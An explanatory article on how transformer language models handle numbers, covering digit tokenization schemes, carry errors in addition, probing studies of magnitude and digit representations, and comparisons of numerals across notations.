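# Numerical reasoning in transformer language models: arithmetic, comparison, units and the benchmarks that test them

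## What handling a number requires of a language model

Numeracy, in a language model, is the ability to read, compare, convert and calculate with the numbers in a text. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and people often give them documents full of numbers, such as invoices, laboratory reports and spreadsheets. Numbers are awkward for these programs because a small change in the text can greatly change the value. For example, "1,000" and "10,000" look nearly alike but differ by a factor of ten. The model has to work out from the text how large a number is, what it measures and what to do with it.

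A numeral is the written form of a number, such as "580" or "5.8 × 10^2". A number's magnitude is how large it is, which is the same for both of those numerals. A quantity is a number together with its unit, such as 110 cm.

### From text to the next token

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. It does this by giving every possible next word a probability. After "So long and thanks for", their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To write, the model picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and predicts again. Each prediction uses all the text so far, whether the user or the model wrote it.

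Before a language model's network runs, a separate routine splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common English word is usually one token, but a numeral may be one or several, and where it is split affects the model's arithmetic.

Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens through a series of layers. The network first replaces each token with a list of numbers (512 of them in the original transformer), and each layer then revises every list. In their 2025 textbook draft, Jurafsky and Martin put the usual number of layers at 12 to 96 or more. The list for a given token at a given layer is called a hidden state, and any information the model has computed about a numeral by that layer must be in the hidden states.

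A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens: for each token it computes a set of weights over that token and the earlier ones, then takes a weighted sum of what their hidden states contain. The second, the feed-forward part, processes each token's list separately. Neither part overwrites the old list. Both add to it, as the update rule in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) shows:

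hidden state after layer ℓ = hidden state after layer ℓ − 1 + attention output + feed-forward output

In a left-to-right model, attention at each token draws only on that token and earlier ones. In the text "850 g", the hidden state at "g" can therefore hold both the number and its unit, but the hidden state at "850" contains no information from the "g" that follows.

After the last layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Each run through the network, called a forward pass, yields one output token, so an answer of twenty tokens takes twenty passes. These passes form a chain, and *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025) describes each computation in it as dependent on the ones before.

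This machinery suits arithmetic badly in at least two respects. First, a forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so the network has the same number of stages to prepare its next token whether the question is 2 + 2 or the product of two ten-digit numbers. Second, the model writes an answer from left to right, whereas pupils learn to add from right to left, carrying whenever a column's total reaches ten. Changing the last digit of one number can change the first digit of the answer, as when 467 + 532 gives 999 but 467 + 533 gives 1,000. A model that answers immediately must therefore account for every carry before it produces the first digit.

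### Five demands

Handling the numbers in even a short text can require a language model to do several different things. For example, a delivery note might read, "Parcel A weighs 2.4 kg and parcel B weighs 850 g. Parcel A holds 12 lamps at 38 euros each."

| Demand | Question | Right answer | An error in this demand alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a numeral's value | How does one write 850 in scientific notation? | 8.5 × 10^2 | 8.5 × 10^3 |
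| Comparing two values | Which is larger, 12 or 38? | 38 | 12 |
| Calculating | What is 12 × 38? | 456 | 446 |
| Applying a unit | What do the parcels weigh together? | 3.25 kg | 852.4 kg |
| Choosing the right numbers | What do the lamps cost in all? | 456 euros | 91.2 euros |

The arithmetic in the last two errors is correct, so a better calculator would not have prevented them. The model correctly added 2.4 and 850 to get 852.4, but one figure is in kilograms and the other in grams. It correctly multiplied 2.4 by 38 to get 91.2, but 2.4 is a weight and does not belong in the price calculation. Someone who sees only that the final answer is wrong cannot tell which requirement the model failed to meet.

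The demands also differ in how much they depend on the surrounding text. A model can answer "Which is larger, 12 or 38?" from the numerals alone, but to work out the price of the lamps it must also use the words around them to choose which numbers to multiply. A longer delivery note with dates and order numbers would make that choice harder without changing the multiplication.

### Numeracy and mathematics

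None of the five demands involves finding a proof. In the survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) distinguishes mathematics, which involves abstract reasoning, logic and proof, from numeracy, which is "the literacy of numbers". Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, define numeracy more narrowly, as the ability to represent and compute numbers. They object that popular tests such as GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, blur the distinction between numeracy and mathematics. Such tests use mostly whole numbers from a narrow range and mix arithmetic with understanding a story.

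A language model can be much better at mathematical reasoning than at arithmetic. In 2026 AI systems settled major open problems in mathematics. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains how an internal OpenAI model refuted Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A proof of that kind depends on choosing and combining ideas, in this case from algebraic number theory, and hardly at all on multiplying long numbers without an intermediate step. So a model that gets a long product wrong when it has to answer immediately, or misreports a total, may still be strong at mathematics.

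Ni further divides numeracy into representational and procedural grounding, which is useful for a first sorting of errors. Representational grounding is the link between a numeral and its value. A model has it if its internal representation keeps numbers in the right order, preserves their magnitude, and treats 0.5, 1/2, 5 × 10^−1 and 50% as the same number. Procedural grounding is the faithful execution of arithmetic, which means that the model's results agree with the definition of the operation, even for numbers longer or larger than those in its training data. On this account, a model could recognise that two numerals are equal and still add them wrongly, or apply a correct procedure to the digits without representing how large the numbers are.

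Ni tested the split between representation and procedure on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3, using tasks from a benchmark of elementary number skills. Every configuration scored higher on the representational tasks than on the procedural ones. The average gap was about 19 percentage points on numbers of the benchmark's usual length and 27 on longer ones. This result fits the framework, but it would also appear if the representational tasks were simply easier. How the tasks are sorted is also partly a matter of convention, since Ni classes counting a numeral's digits as representational but picking out a single digit as procedural. The models' ranking changes between the two groups, which is better evidence for the framework because it would not be expected if the tasks differed only in difficulty.

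The framework covers the five demands unevenly. Reading and comparing fall under representation, and calculating falls under procedure. Ni also places the choice of relevant numbers under representation, which stretches the term, since a model may represent the magnitude of 850 perfectly and still mistake it for a price. Ni's own results support this objection. GPT-5.4 had the lowest scores of the tested models on isolated number tasks but the highest on word problems, and Ni suggests a third dimension for the ability to apply numeracy within a text. Ni's taxonomy of eight kinds of task has no separate category for units. Ni mentions them later, in the advice on calculators, as something the model must preserve.

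### Three ways of answering

The same question can test the same model in three different ways, depending on what the model is allowed to do before it gives its final answer.

In a direct answer, the model writes the result without any intermediate steps. Asked for 12 × 38, it must begin writing "456" immediately. A long result may span several tokens, each requiring its own forward pass, but every token is part of the answer, so the model cannot go back and correct a wrong first digit.

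To multiply 12 by 38 with written working, the model writes intermediate steps first: 10 × 38 is 380, 2 × 38 is 76, and the total is 456. This text is also called chain of thought, or reasoning tokens when the model produces it in a separate stretch before its reply. Each step joins the input, so later passes can use attention to look up "380" and "76" instead of computing them again. Each extra token also adds computation, because the model runs through all its layers again to produce it. However, written working makes the output longer, and an error in an early step can spread to everything after it.

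In the third condition, the model can use a calculator or run code. It writes an expression or a short program, separate software executes it, and the result is added to the text. The network no longer has to do the calculation, but it still has to meet the other demands. Ni argues that tool use relocates the need for representational grounding. For example, if the model writes `2.4 + 850` for the weight of the two parcels without converting them to the same unit, the software will still return 852.4. Kreitner and colleagues add that the model must also recognise when a calculation is needed, set it up correctly and wait for the result, each of which takes time or leaves room for error.

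A score therefore means little unless the setting it was measured under is also reported. When Ni switched Gemini 3 from its minimal to its high thinking level, the share of exactly right answers on the longer numbers rose from 63.4% to 85.0%, with 21.3 times as many tokens per request. Either figure could be reported as Gemini 3's accuracy, but the difference between them comes from the thinking level, not from a change in the model.

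You cannot always tell from a setting's name whether a model answered directly. At the minimal level, Gemini 3 used no thinking tokens but produced 169 tokens of visible output per request, against 38 at the high level on the same tasks. The extra text probably included working, in which case the minimal setting was not a clean test of direct answers. It can also be unclear whether a model used a calculator. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use one and checked that the reasoning looked like work done without one, but they could not see what the companies' systems did internally. They treat their results for those models as an upper bound.

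Comparing arithmetic with theorem proving requires the same care. Alon and colleagues quote from the chain of thought that the OpenAI model wrote while working towards the Erdős result, so the proof counts as written working. Comparing it with a multiplication that a model had to answer immediately mixes a difference in conditions with a difference in skills.

Much of the apparent disagreement about how badly language models handle numbers comes from differences in the tasks tested and the amount of written working allowed. Ni states that frontier models "routinely produce incorrect results" when they compare two numbers, add long integers, work with simple fractions or use scientific notation. Some measurements do not support such a broad claim. Kreitner and colleagues tested eight frontier models, including the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on nine kinds of task with numbers of up to 15 significant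 digits. Almost all the models were perfect at finding the smallest or largest number in a list, placing a number in the right interval and sorting. The models were excellent at addition even with little or no written working, but were poor at multiplication and division unless they could write at length.

The results are easier to reconcile than the descriptions. Ni's lowest overall scores on the benchmark of elementary number skills come from unusually long numbers. That benchmark also includes fractions, which Kreitner and colleagues left out of their nine tasks. Ni's claim holds for some operations, formats and lengths, especially when the model has to answer directly, but it is too strong as a description of how frontier models compare or add numbers of everyday size.

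## How numbers are split into tokens

The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, determines which digits the network receives together. If "830" is one token, the network starts with a single list of numbers for all three digits, and that list doesn't explicitly show that the first digit is 8. The model has to learn this in training, separately for every such token. If the tokenizer splits the numeral into 8, 3 and 0, the model receives each digit separately but has to infer from the 8's position that it means eight hundred.

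### Byte pair encoding

Most language models use byte pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary of tokens from a large sample of text. It starts with single characters, finds the two neighbouring tokens that occur together most often, and merges them into a new token throughout the sample. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose in advance. To split a new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order.

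Building tokens from frequent strings works well for words, where strings such as "ing" tend to be useful units. In numerals, frequency has little to do with place value. A text full of dates contains many 1s followed by 9s, so "19" may become a token early, although it stands for 1,900 in 1950 and 190 in 3194. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) found that GPT-3's vocabulary had tokens for nearly all three-digit multiples of ten but otherwise followed no clear pattern, so a number like 710 could be one token while 711 was two. Numbers of the same length also split in different places. A model trained on these tokens has to learn to add over many combinations of splits, and some researchers avoid this by putting spaces or commas between the digits.

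### Single digits and groups of three

Developers can prevent irregular splits with a pretokenizer, a rule that cuts the text into chunks before any merging. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) explains that tokens never cross a chunk boundary, so the rule limits which tokens can form. The rule can make every digit its own chunk, and therefore its own token. If it instead cuts a run of digits after every third digit, a token can hold up to three digits, and the vocabulary needs 1,110 number tokens to cover every string of one, two or three digits, including those with leading zeros, such as "080".

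| Scheme | Model families |
|---|---|
| Byte pair encoding with no cap on digits | GPT-2, GPT-3, Claude 2.1, the first OLMo |
| One digit per token | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, Gemma 1 to 3, Qwen |
| Groups of up to three, starting from the left | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3, Motif 3 |
| Groups of up to three, starting from the right | Arcee Trinity |

Both regular schemes are still in use. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026) describes Qwen's tokenizer as splitting numbers into single digits, while the technical report *Motif 3* (2026) gives a rule that allows groups of one to three digits. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu say in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) that OpenAI's recent open models also use groups of one to three. Outsiders cannot tell which scheme a closed model uses if its maker does not document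 the tokenizer.

### Where the groups begin

A tokenizer can group digits in threes from either end of a number. Singh and Strouse use the sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 to show why the direction matters.

From the left: 830|208|0 + 352|945|6 = 118|315|36

From the right: 8|302|080 + 3|529|456 = 11|831|536

With right-to-left groups, tokens in the same position from the end have the same place value. The last tokens give 080 + 456 = 536, the middle ones give 302 + 529 = 831, and the first ones give 8 + 3 = 11. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, write the rule for each token of the answer as

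answer token = (first token + second token + carry) mod 1000

where the carry is 0 or 1 and "mod 1000" means keeping only the last three digits.

With left-to-right groups, 830 and 352 are both in units of ten thousand, but 118 is in units of a hundred thousand, because the answer has one more digit than the numbers being added. The first pair sums to 1182, or 1183 with the carry from the second pair. Only 118 fits in the first answer token, so the 3 becomes the first digit of the next token, 315, and the 15 comes from the second pair. The model therefore has to combine digits from two sums to write one token.

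This misalignment happens only when the answer is longer than the numbers being added. In 130|208|0 + 352|945|6 = 483|153|6, the groups line up. Because grouping starts from the left, a group's value depends on the length of the number: 830 means 8.3 million at the start of 8302080 but 830 thousand at the start of 830208. *IGC* (2025), a paper on building a calculator into Llama 3.1, likewise notes that with that model's tokenizer, the token that holds a given digit, counting from the right, depends on how long the number is.

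### The comma experiments

Singh and Strouse measured the effect in the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used 90 addition problems with numbers of seven to nine digits, put eight solved examples before each one, and had the model give the sum directly. OpenAI's interface accepted text rather than tokens, so they forced right-to-left groups by adding commas, as in 8,302,080. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

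The familiarity of commas in long numbers does not seem to explain why they helped, since spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well. Commas also add tokens, and each extra output token gives the model another forward pass. To test whether this extra computation explained the improvement, Singh and Strouse put separators in the left-to-right positions (830,208,0) and, in another version, added spaces around the plus and equals signs. Neither change closed the accuracy gap, and the left-to-right separators often made accuracy worse.

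They then ran 1,300 problems in which they controlled the length of the answer. With left-to-right groups, GPT-3.5 got only 33 out of 400 (8.25%) right when the answer was longer than both numbers. In 365 of the 367 failures, it wrote the first three digits correctly and the fourth one wrong. In the other two, it gave no valid answer or one of the wrong length. The fourth digit belongs to the sum of the first pair of tokens but falls in the answer's second token, like the 3 in 118|315|36. GPT-3.5 spread its probability almost evenly over the ten digits, so it was close to guessing. The number of carries made no clear difference.

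With the same left-to-right groups, GPT-3.5 got 844 out of 900 problems right when the answer was as long as at least one of the numbers. In 600 of those problems, the two numbers had different lengths, so their groups did not line up with each other. GPT-3.5 evidently handled this misalignment much better than an answer whose groups matched neither number.

With either grouping, most of the remaining wrong answers were off by one in the last digit of a token, which is the digit that a carry from the next token would change.

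GPT-3.5 could also regroup the digits itself, but only by writing out the conversion. When the solved examples showed it how to rewrite the problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the question already had commas. Writing only the answer with commas helped less.

### Newer models

The effect persisted in the later versions of GPT-3.5 that Singh and Strouse tested. It shrank in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which they presume is a smaller model. They suggest that larger models are better at overcoming the effect.

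Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, ran a better-controlled test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that let them input tokens directly. They gave it 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. Grouping the digits from the right raised its accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2% without separators or retraining, even though the model had been trained on digits grouped from the left. The text was identical in both conditions, so neither familiar formatting nor extra commas can explain the gain.

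Llama-3.1-8B is a small model by current standards. The frontier models that Kreitner and colleagues tested hardly needed written working to add, so if any of them group digits from the left, doing so no longer makes their sums much less accurate. The direction of grouping probably matters most for small models that have to answer without written working.

Some developers have changed their tokenizers anyway. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026) group digits from the right in Trinity Large, an open model with 400 billion parameters, and cite Singh and Strouse as their reason. Their first version of the rule could take minutes to process a single document with a very long string of digits, so they replaced it with a three-stage procedure that gives the same splits for runs of up to 510 digits.

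Grouping from the right is poorly suited to the digits after a decimal point, where place value counts from the left. Trinity's rule applies to any run of digits, so it would split the decimals of 3.14159 into 14|159, and what the 14 stands for would again depend on how many digits follow. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (Chetverina, 2026) proposes grouping whole numbers from the right and decimals from the left, and marking each group with its magnitude. Chetverina has not yet tested the scheme.

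Some evidence also comes from models trained specifically to compare tokenizers. In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) scored tokenizers on measures that included how closely their splits match right-to-left groups of three digits. The measures of digit handling correlated with the accuracy of models trained with those tokenizers, but the tokenizers also differed in other ways. Dutulescu and colleagues cite controlled experiments from 2024 in which single-digit tokens consistently gave better arithmetic than larger groups.

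### Tokenisation as a matter of output

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, argue that tokenisation acts mainly through what the model has to write, whereas most of this work focuses on how the model reads a number. In training, a language model predicts one token at a time and learns from its error on that token. The number of digits in an output token therefore determines how much of the answer the model must compute in one forward pass.

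When a model computes 347 + 231 = 578 and 578 is one token, it has to work out all three digits in a single pass, and training gives no partial credit for getting two of them right. If each digit is a token, the model writes 5, then 7, then 8. It gets feedback on each digit and can use the earlier digits to compute the later ones. The chance of guessing the whole answer at random is 1/1000 either way, but predicting one digit at a time divides the problem into three easier ones.

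An ordinary model uses the same tokenizer for input and output, so the effects of input and output tokenization can't be separated. To separate them, Baeumel and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on three-digit addition, each with about 3.4 million parameters. They varied input and output tokenization independently, either splitting numbers into digits or keeping them whole.

The main experiment used reversed digits, so that 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. Reversal makes addition easier for a model that writes from left to right, because the units come first and each carry goes into a digit the model has yet to write. For 467 + 533, the model starts with 7 + 3, writes 0 and carries 1 to the tens, as a pupil would. Singh and Strouse point to two studies from 2023 in which reversing the digits improved addition. Grouping digits from the right, by contrast, changes where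 the number is split, but the model still writes the group with the highest place value first.

The table gives average accuracy for the best saved versions of each model, in reverse and in the usual order.

| Model reads | Model writes | Reversed digits | Usual order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100% | 100% |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6% | 100% |
| Digits | Whole numbers | 98.9% | 95.7% |
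| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3% | 89.9% |

In the usual order, the output format mattered most. Models that wrote digits were perfect and models that wrote whole numbers made mistakes, whichever format they read. In reversed order, a model that read digits and wrote whole numbers did as well as one that did the opposite, and only the models that used whole numbers for both input and output fell clearly behind. Baeumel and colleagues base their claim partly on the course of training, during which models with the same output format behaved alike. But reading separate digits clearly improved the final accuracy of a model that had to write whole numbers.

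Their stronger evidence comes from inside the models. They trained probes, small models that predict a property from the hidden states, to recover each digit of the answer at the equals sign. With reversed digits, the probes recovered all three digits from models that wrote whole numbers, but only the first from models that wrote single digits, with the others near chance. This pattern held however the model read its input. In the usual order, where the first digit depends on later ones through the carry, models that wrote single digits did hold some information about the later digits. The probes' accuracy on the second digit rose from 11% with reversed digits to 29% in the usual order for models that read single digits, and from 12% to 69% for models that read whole numbers.

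The earlier experiments appear to conflict with the view that input hardly matters. Zheng and colleagues gained 34 percentage points by regrouping the digits in Llama's input, and GPT-3.5 did best when both the problem and the answer were in right-to-left groups. I think both sets of results can be right because they concern different things. Baeumel and colleagues varied how many digits a token holds, in numbers too short for groups to be misaligned, whereas the earlier studies kept groups of three and varied whether they lined up. Baeumel and colleagues also acknowledge having no direct evidence from large models.

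Their argument affects how to interpret comparisons between models. If one model writes numbers one digit at a time and another writes them in groups of three digits, the two have learned different tasks, and a gap in their scores may partly reflect that. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that only 11 mentioned how the models split numbers, while 83 compared models with different schemes without mentioning the difference.

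### One digit or several

Neither regular scheme is better in every respect. The comparison below uses 8302080 + 3529456 and counts the plus and equals signs as one token each.

| | One digit per token | Groups of up to three |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the question | 16 | 8 |
| Forward passes to write the answer | 8 | 3 |
| Possible values of a full token | 10 | 1,000 |
| Places where a carry can cross between answer tokens | 7 | 2 |

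Splitting numbers into single digits makes each step easier and gives the model more computation per answer, but it also takes more tokens. The extra tokens add up in written working, where a model may copy the same number several times. Kreitner and colleagues argue that models already use many tokens to reason about basic sums, and that splitting numbers makes this worse. Encodings that fit any number into a single token aim to avoid the problem. Single digits also have a disadvantage in training. Singh and Strouse note that, for a fixed number of training tokens, a model sees more numerical data when digits are grouped in threes.

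Putting more digits in each token makes each step of arithmetic harder, but a big enough model can learn to do it. Fu and colleagues trained transformers with 300 million parameters to add numbers of up to nine digits, using three-digit tokens. The models learned similar internal representations with either of two training algorithms. When every number was below 1,000, and so fit in a single token, the results varied between runs, and one run never learned to handle new sums.

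The best split also depends on what the number is for. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, point out that three-digit groups suit arithmetic but not dates. The year 2024 becomes 202|4 when grouped from the left and 2|024 when grouped from the right, and neither matches how people usually read it.

### What tokenisation does not explain

Single-digit tokens remove the problem of misaligned groups, but a model that writes the leftmost digit first still has to predict the carries. Baeumel and colleagues report that large models tend to look only one digit ahead when they add, which would make them prone to errors on longer chains of carries. Even with better grouping, Llama got about 30% of the ten-digit problems wrong.

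The tokenizer also cannot explain why one model does well on some tasks and badly on others. The frontier models were much better at addition than at multiplication, although each used the same tokenizer for both. Raising Gemini 3's thinking level made it more accurate without changing how it split numbers.

None of these splits encodes a number's magnitude. The token 8 is the same at the start of 8302080 and 83. According to Chetverina's summary of earlier comparisons, models with single-digit tokens learn from less data but still have difficulty with magnitude, which they must infer from each digit's position.

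## How size is represented, and how two numbers are compared

Since tokens do not encode a numeral's magnitude, researchers look for it in the model's hidden states, using probes. They run many numerals through the model, record the hidden state at each numeral's last token in a chosen layer, and fit a formula that predicts the number from that hidden state. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

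prediction = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The researchers then test the probe on numbers they left out of the fitting. If it predicts those well, the hidden state contains information about the number in a form the probe can read.

A successful probe does not show that the model uses this information. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, warn that probes sometimes extract information that has no bearing on the model's behaviour. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes. A failed probe does not show that the information is absent, since it may be there in a form too complicated for that probe. A probe with too many weights can fit almost anything. When Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, fitted probes with 4,096 weights to only 26 numbers, the probes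 fit perfectly at every layer, so the fit could not show which layers represented magnitude best.

### Early evidence from embeddings

Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, started from a surprising result by NAQANet, then the best system on DROP, a reading test with many questions about the numbers in a passage. NAQANet scored 49 out of 100 overall but 89 on questions about which of two things was larger, although its designers had given it no component for magnitude or comparison.

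To find the source of this ability, Wallace and colleagues tested embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words or tokens in a network. They trained small networks to do three tasks from embeddings alone: find the largest of five numbers of similar size, recover a number's value (decoding), and add two numbers. The networks trained on 80% of the whole numbers in a range and were tested on the rest. These are the results for 0 to 9,999, where the errors are root mean square errors:

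| Embedding | Largest of five found | Decoding error | Addition error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random lists | 21% | 2,883 | 4,389 |
| GloVe (one list per whole word) | 72% | 174 | 180 |
| ELMo (reads characters) | 76% | 62 | 46 |
| BERT (reads word pieces) | 52% | 432 | 455 |
| Character network, untrained | 84% | 44 | 69 |
| Character network, trained on the task | 88% | 12 | 15 |

GloVe learns from which words occur near each other, so a model can evidently learn something about magnitude from ordinary text. BERT, the only transformer in the table, did worse than GloVe. Wallace and colleagues suspect this is because its tokenizer can split two numbers of similar value in very different ways.

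The untrained character network shows how much a probe can do by itself. Its weights were random, so it had learned nothing about numbers, yet it beat every pre-trained embedding in the table at finding the largest number. It passed on the characters in a usable form, and the probe, a small network trained on top of it, learned their numerical values. A low score can also reflect a weak probe, since the probe found the largest number in only 68% of lists even when the embedding was the number's value on a logarithmic scale.

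All the embeddings did worse outside the training range. After training on numbers from 0 to 150, the network using ELMo found the largest of five numbers 65% of the time when they lay between 151 and 160, and 38% when they went up to 200. With BERT, the figures were 35% and 14%. In decoding, a network that used BERT and was trained on numbers between −500 and 500 usually gave answers near the top of that range for larger numbers. NAQANet had the same weakness. Its score on questions about the longest, shortest or largest item fell from 67.7 to 32.0 when Wallace and colleagues multiplied the numbers in each passage by a random factor between 11 and 100. Adding altered passages to the training data helped considerably.

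### Magnitude along one direction

Later studies probed the hidden states of large language models and proposed two accounts of how these models store numbers. According to one, a model stores magnitude along a single direction, so moving a hidden state in that direction increases the number it represents.

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, probed two Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B on addition questions with numbers of two to ten digits. Linear probes predicted each number's base-2 logarithm, which rises by 1 whenever the number doubles. The predictions correlated strongly with the true values at every layer. A non-linear probe did no better, which suggests that the models encode the logarithm roughly linearly.

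The encoding was only approximate. At every layer, fewer than half of the predictions came within 1% of the true number. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the probe gave similar predictions for numbers of the same length, as if only the digit count were encoded. By the middle layers, the predictions tracked the numbers closely. Zhu and colleagues also fitted probes to random numbers that had as many digits as the real ones but did not appear in the question. Those probes did worse, so the original probes had detected more than length.

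Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the direction affects the model's answers. They pushed Mistral's hidden states along it in six consecutive layers, and the model gave a larger sum in up to 73% of cases, far more often than in their comparison condition. They counted any larger answer as a success, so the test shows that the direction influences the answer's size but not that it sets a particular value.

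"Linearly" in the title describes how the probe reads the hidden state, but the quantity it reads is a logarithm. Cacioli cites the study as evidence for a linear scale, in conflict with work that found a logarithmic one, but much of that conflict comes from using "linear" to describe both the probe and the scale.

### One digit at a time

On the other account, the model stores each digit separately. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, first examined the mistakes models make. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, and about 80% of the errors affected a single digit. For a sum of 833, it was more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. A model that added magnitudes with a little noise would be expected to give wrong answers close to the right one.

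Levy and Geva therefore trained a probe for each digit. The probe places the digits 0 to 9 around a circle, so that 9 sits next to 0:

digit t → (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

For numbers up to 2,000, these probes recovered every digit correctly 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Probes for digits in most other bases rarely exceeded 20%, and a probe that treated the whole number as one point on a circle succeeded less than 1% of the time. The Llama result is more surprising because its tokenizer turns every number below 1,000 into a single token, so the model must have learned in training which digits each token contains.

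Levy and Geva also edited the digits. Moving a hidden state to the opposite side of the circle for the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. When Llama then had to add 0 to the edited number, it gave exactly the intended result in 10 to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and a close result in about half. A similar edit along a single magnitude direction gave the intended result less than 1% of the time. The model seems to use the digit representation, but the low rate of exact results suggests that it also uses something else. Levy and Geva accept that a model may hold several representations of the same number.

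### Whether the accounts conflict

The two accounts are compatible, because a hidden state has thousands of entries and can hold both a rough magnitude and a set of digits. Zhu and colleagues found signs of both in one experiment. While Mistral worked out 5678 + 1234, they replaced the hidden state at the 6 with the one from the same place in 9999. Their probes could read the value of the digits so far from this hidden state, and the swap changed it from 56 to 99. But the answer changed from 6912 to 7212, as though only the 6 had become a 9. The hidden state contained the running value, but the model used the single digit to add.

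Cacioli measured how far apart the hidden states for different numbers lie. In Llama-3-8B, the rank correlation between these distances and the differences between the numbers' logarithms was as high as 0.96, compared with at most 0.69 for the plain differences. The logarithmic scale also fit better in Mistral and Qwen models. Cacioli concludes that digit structure is real but secondary, because magnitude explained 55 to 63% of the variation in distance and the number of digits explained 8 to 15%.

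That comparison does not test Levy and Geva's account, which concerns which digits a number has rather than how many. In addition, most of Cacioli's 26 numbers were single digits or round numbers such as 40 and 700, so their digits could vary little independently of magnitude. The experiment supports a logarithmic scale over a linear one, but it does not show how much of the hidden state represents digits.

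Cacioli's results also show why finding a representation in a model is weak evidence that the model uses it. The logarithmic pattern was strongest in Llama's later layers, but shifting the hidden states in those layers along the magnitude direction changed the model's comparisons hardly more than shifting them in a random direction. In an early layer, where the pattern was weaker, a shift along the magnitude direction had about four times the effect of a random one, though the effect was still small, at 2.8 percentage points. Cacioli notes that the later layers may use magnitude in ways that a shift along one line would not detect.

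### Comparing numbers in different notations

Comparing 5.7 × 10^2 with 580 is a good test of magnitude, because the model must interpret the exponent before it can match up the digits. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026), the models compared numerals in the same notation with 100% accuracy but made many mistakes when the notations differed.

Yuchi and colleagues built 11,200 pairs from numbers of two to nine digits, with one numeral of each pair in scientific notation. They used 8,000 for training, 1,600 for choosing settings and 1,600 for the final test. They gave seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters one solved example and had them answer directly.

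Linear probes on Mistral-7B recovered the magnitudes with a median error of 2.3%, or about 13 for 580. On numerals from real scientific papers, the median error was 19.06%, or about 110 for 580. Yuchi and colleagues attribute the lower error to the uniform wording of their questions, which the probes had fitted closely. A probe trained only on ordinary numerals did much worse on scientific notation, and vice versa. One probe can cover both notations if it is trained on both, but the model does not seem to store them in exactly the same way.

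Another probe predicted which number was larger from the hidden state at the end of the question. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of the models' own answers, before and after further training (fine-tuning) on the 8,000 pairs.

| Model | Probe | Own answers | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.62 | 57.81 | 86.69 | 89.69 |
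| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.38 | 64.19 | 84.06 | 95.19 |
| Llama-2-7B | 98.44 | 50.81 | 94.44 | 94.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.81 | 55.06 | 96.44 | 95.81 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.44 | 50.00 | 95.69 | 99.31 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 93.50 | 53.44 | 87.75 | 90.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.88 | 70.00 | 96.19 | 99.00 |

GPT-4.1 answered 94.19% of the questions correctly and GPT-4.1-mini 92.12%. Both are closed models, so Yuchi and colleagues could not probe them.

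The gap between the first two columns overstates how much the models encode but don't use in their answers, because the probe learned from 8,000 pairs while the model saw one example. After fine-tuning on the same pairs, the models averaged 91.61%, not far below the probes. Some of the original failures also had little to do with magnitude. Llama-2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in the solved example, Llama-2's choice switched position too, so it was copying the position of the example's answer. With up to five examples, every model improved.

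The probe, rather than the model, may also have done some of the comparing. If the hidden state at the end of the question contains the logarithms of both numbers, a linear probe only has to subtract one from the other to find the larger number. Yuchi and colleagues tested this by training a probe to predict the difference between the logarithms. In three models, it did about as well as the probe trained to identify the larger number. In the other four, the probe trained to identify the larger number was much better when the two values were close, which suggests that those models had already made the comparison.

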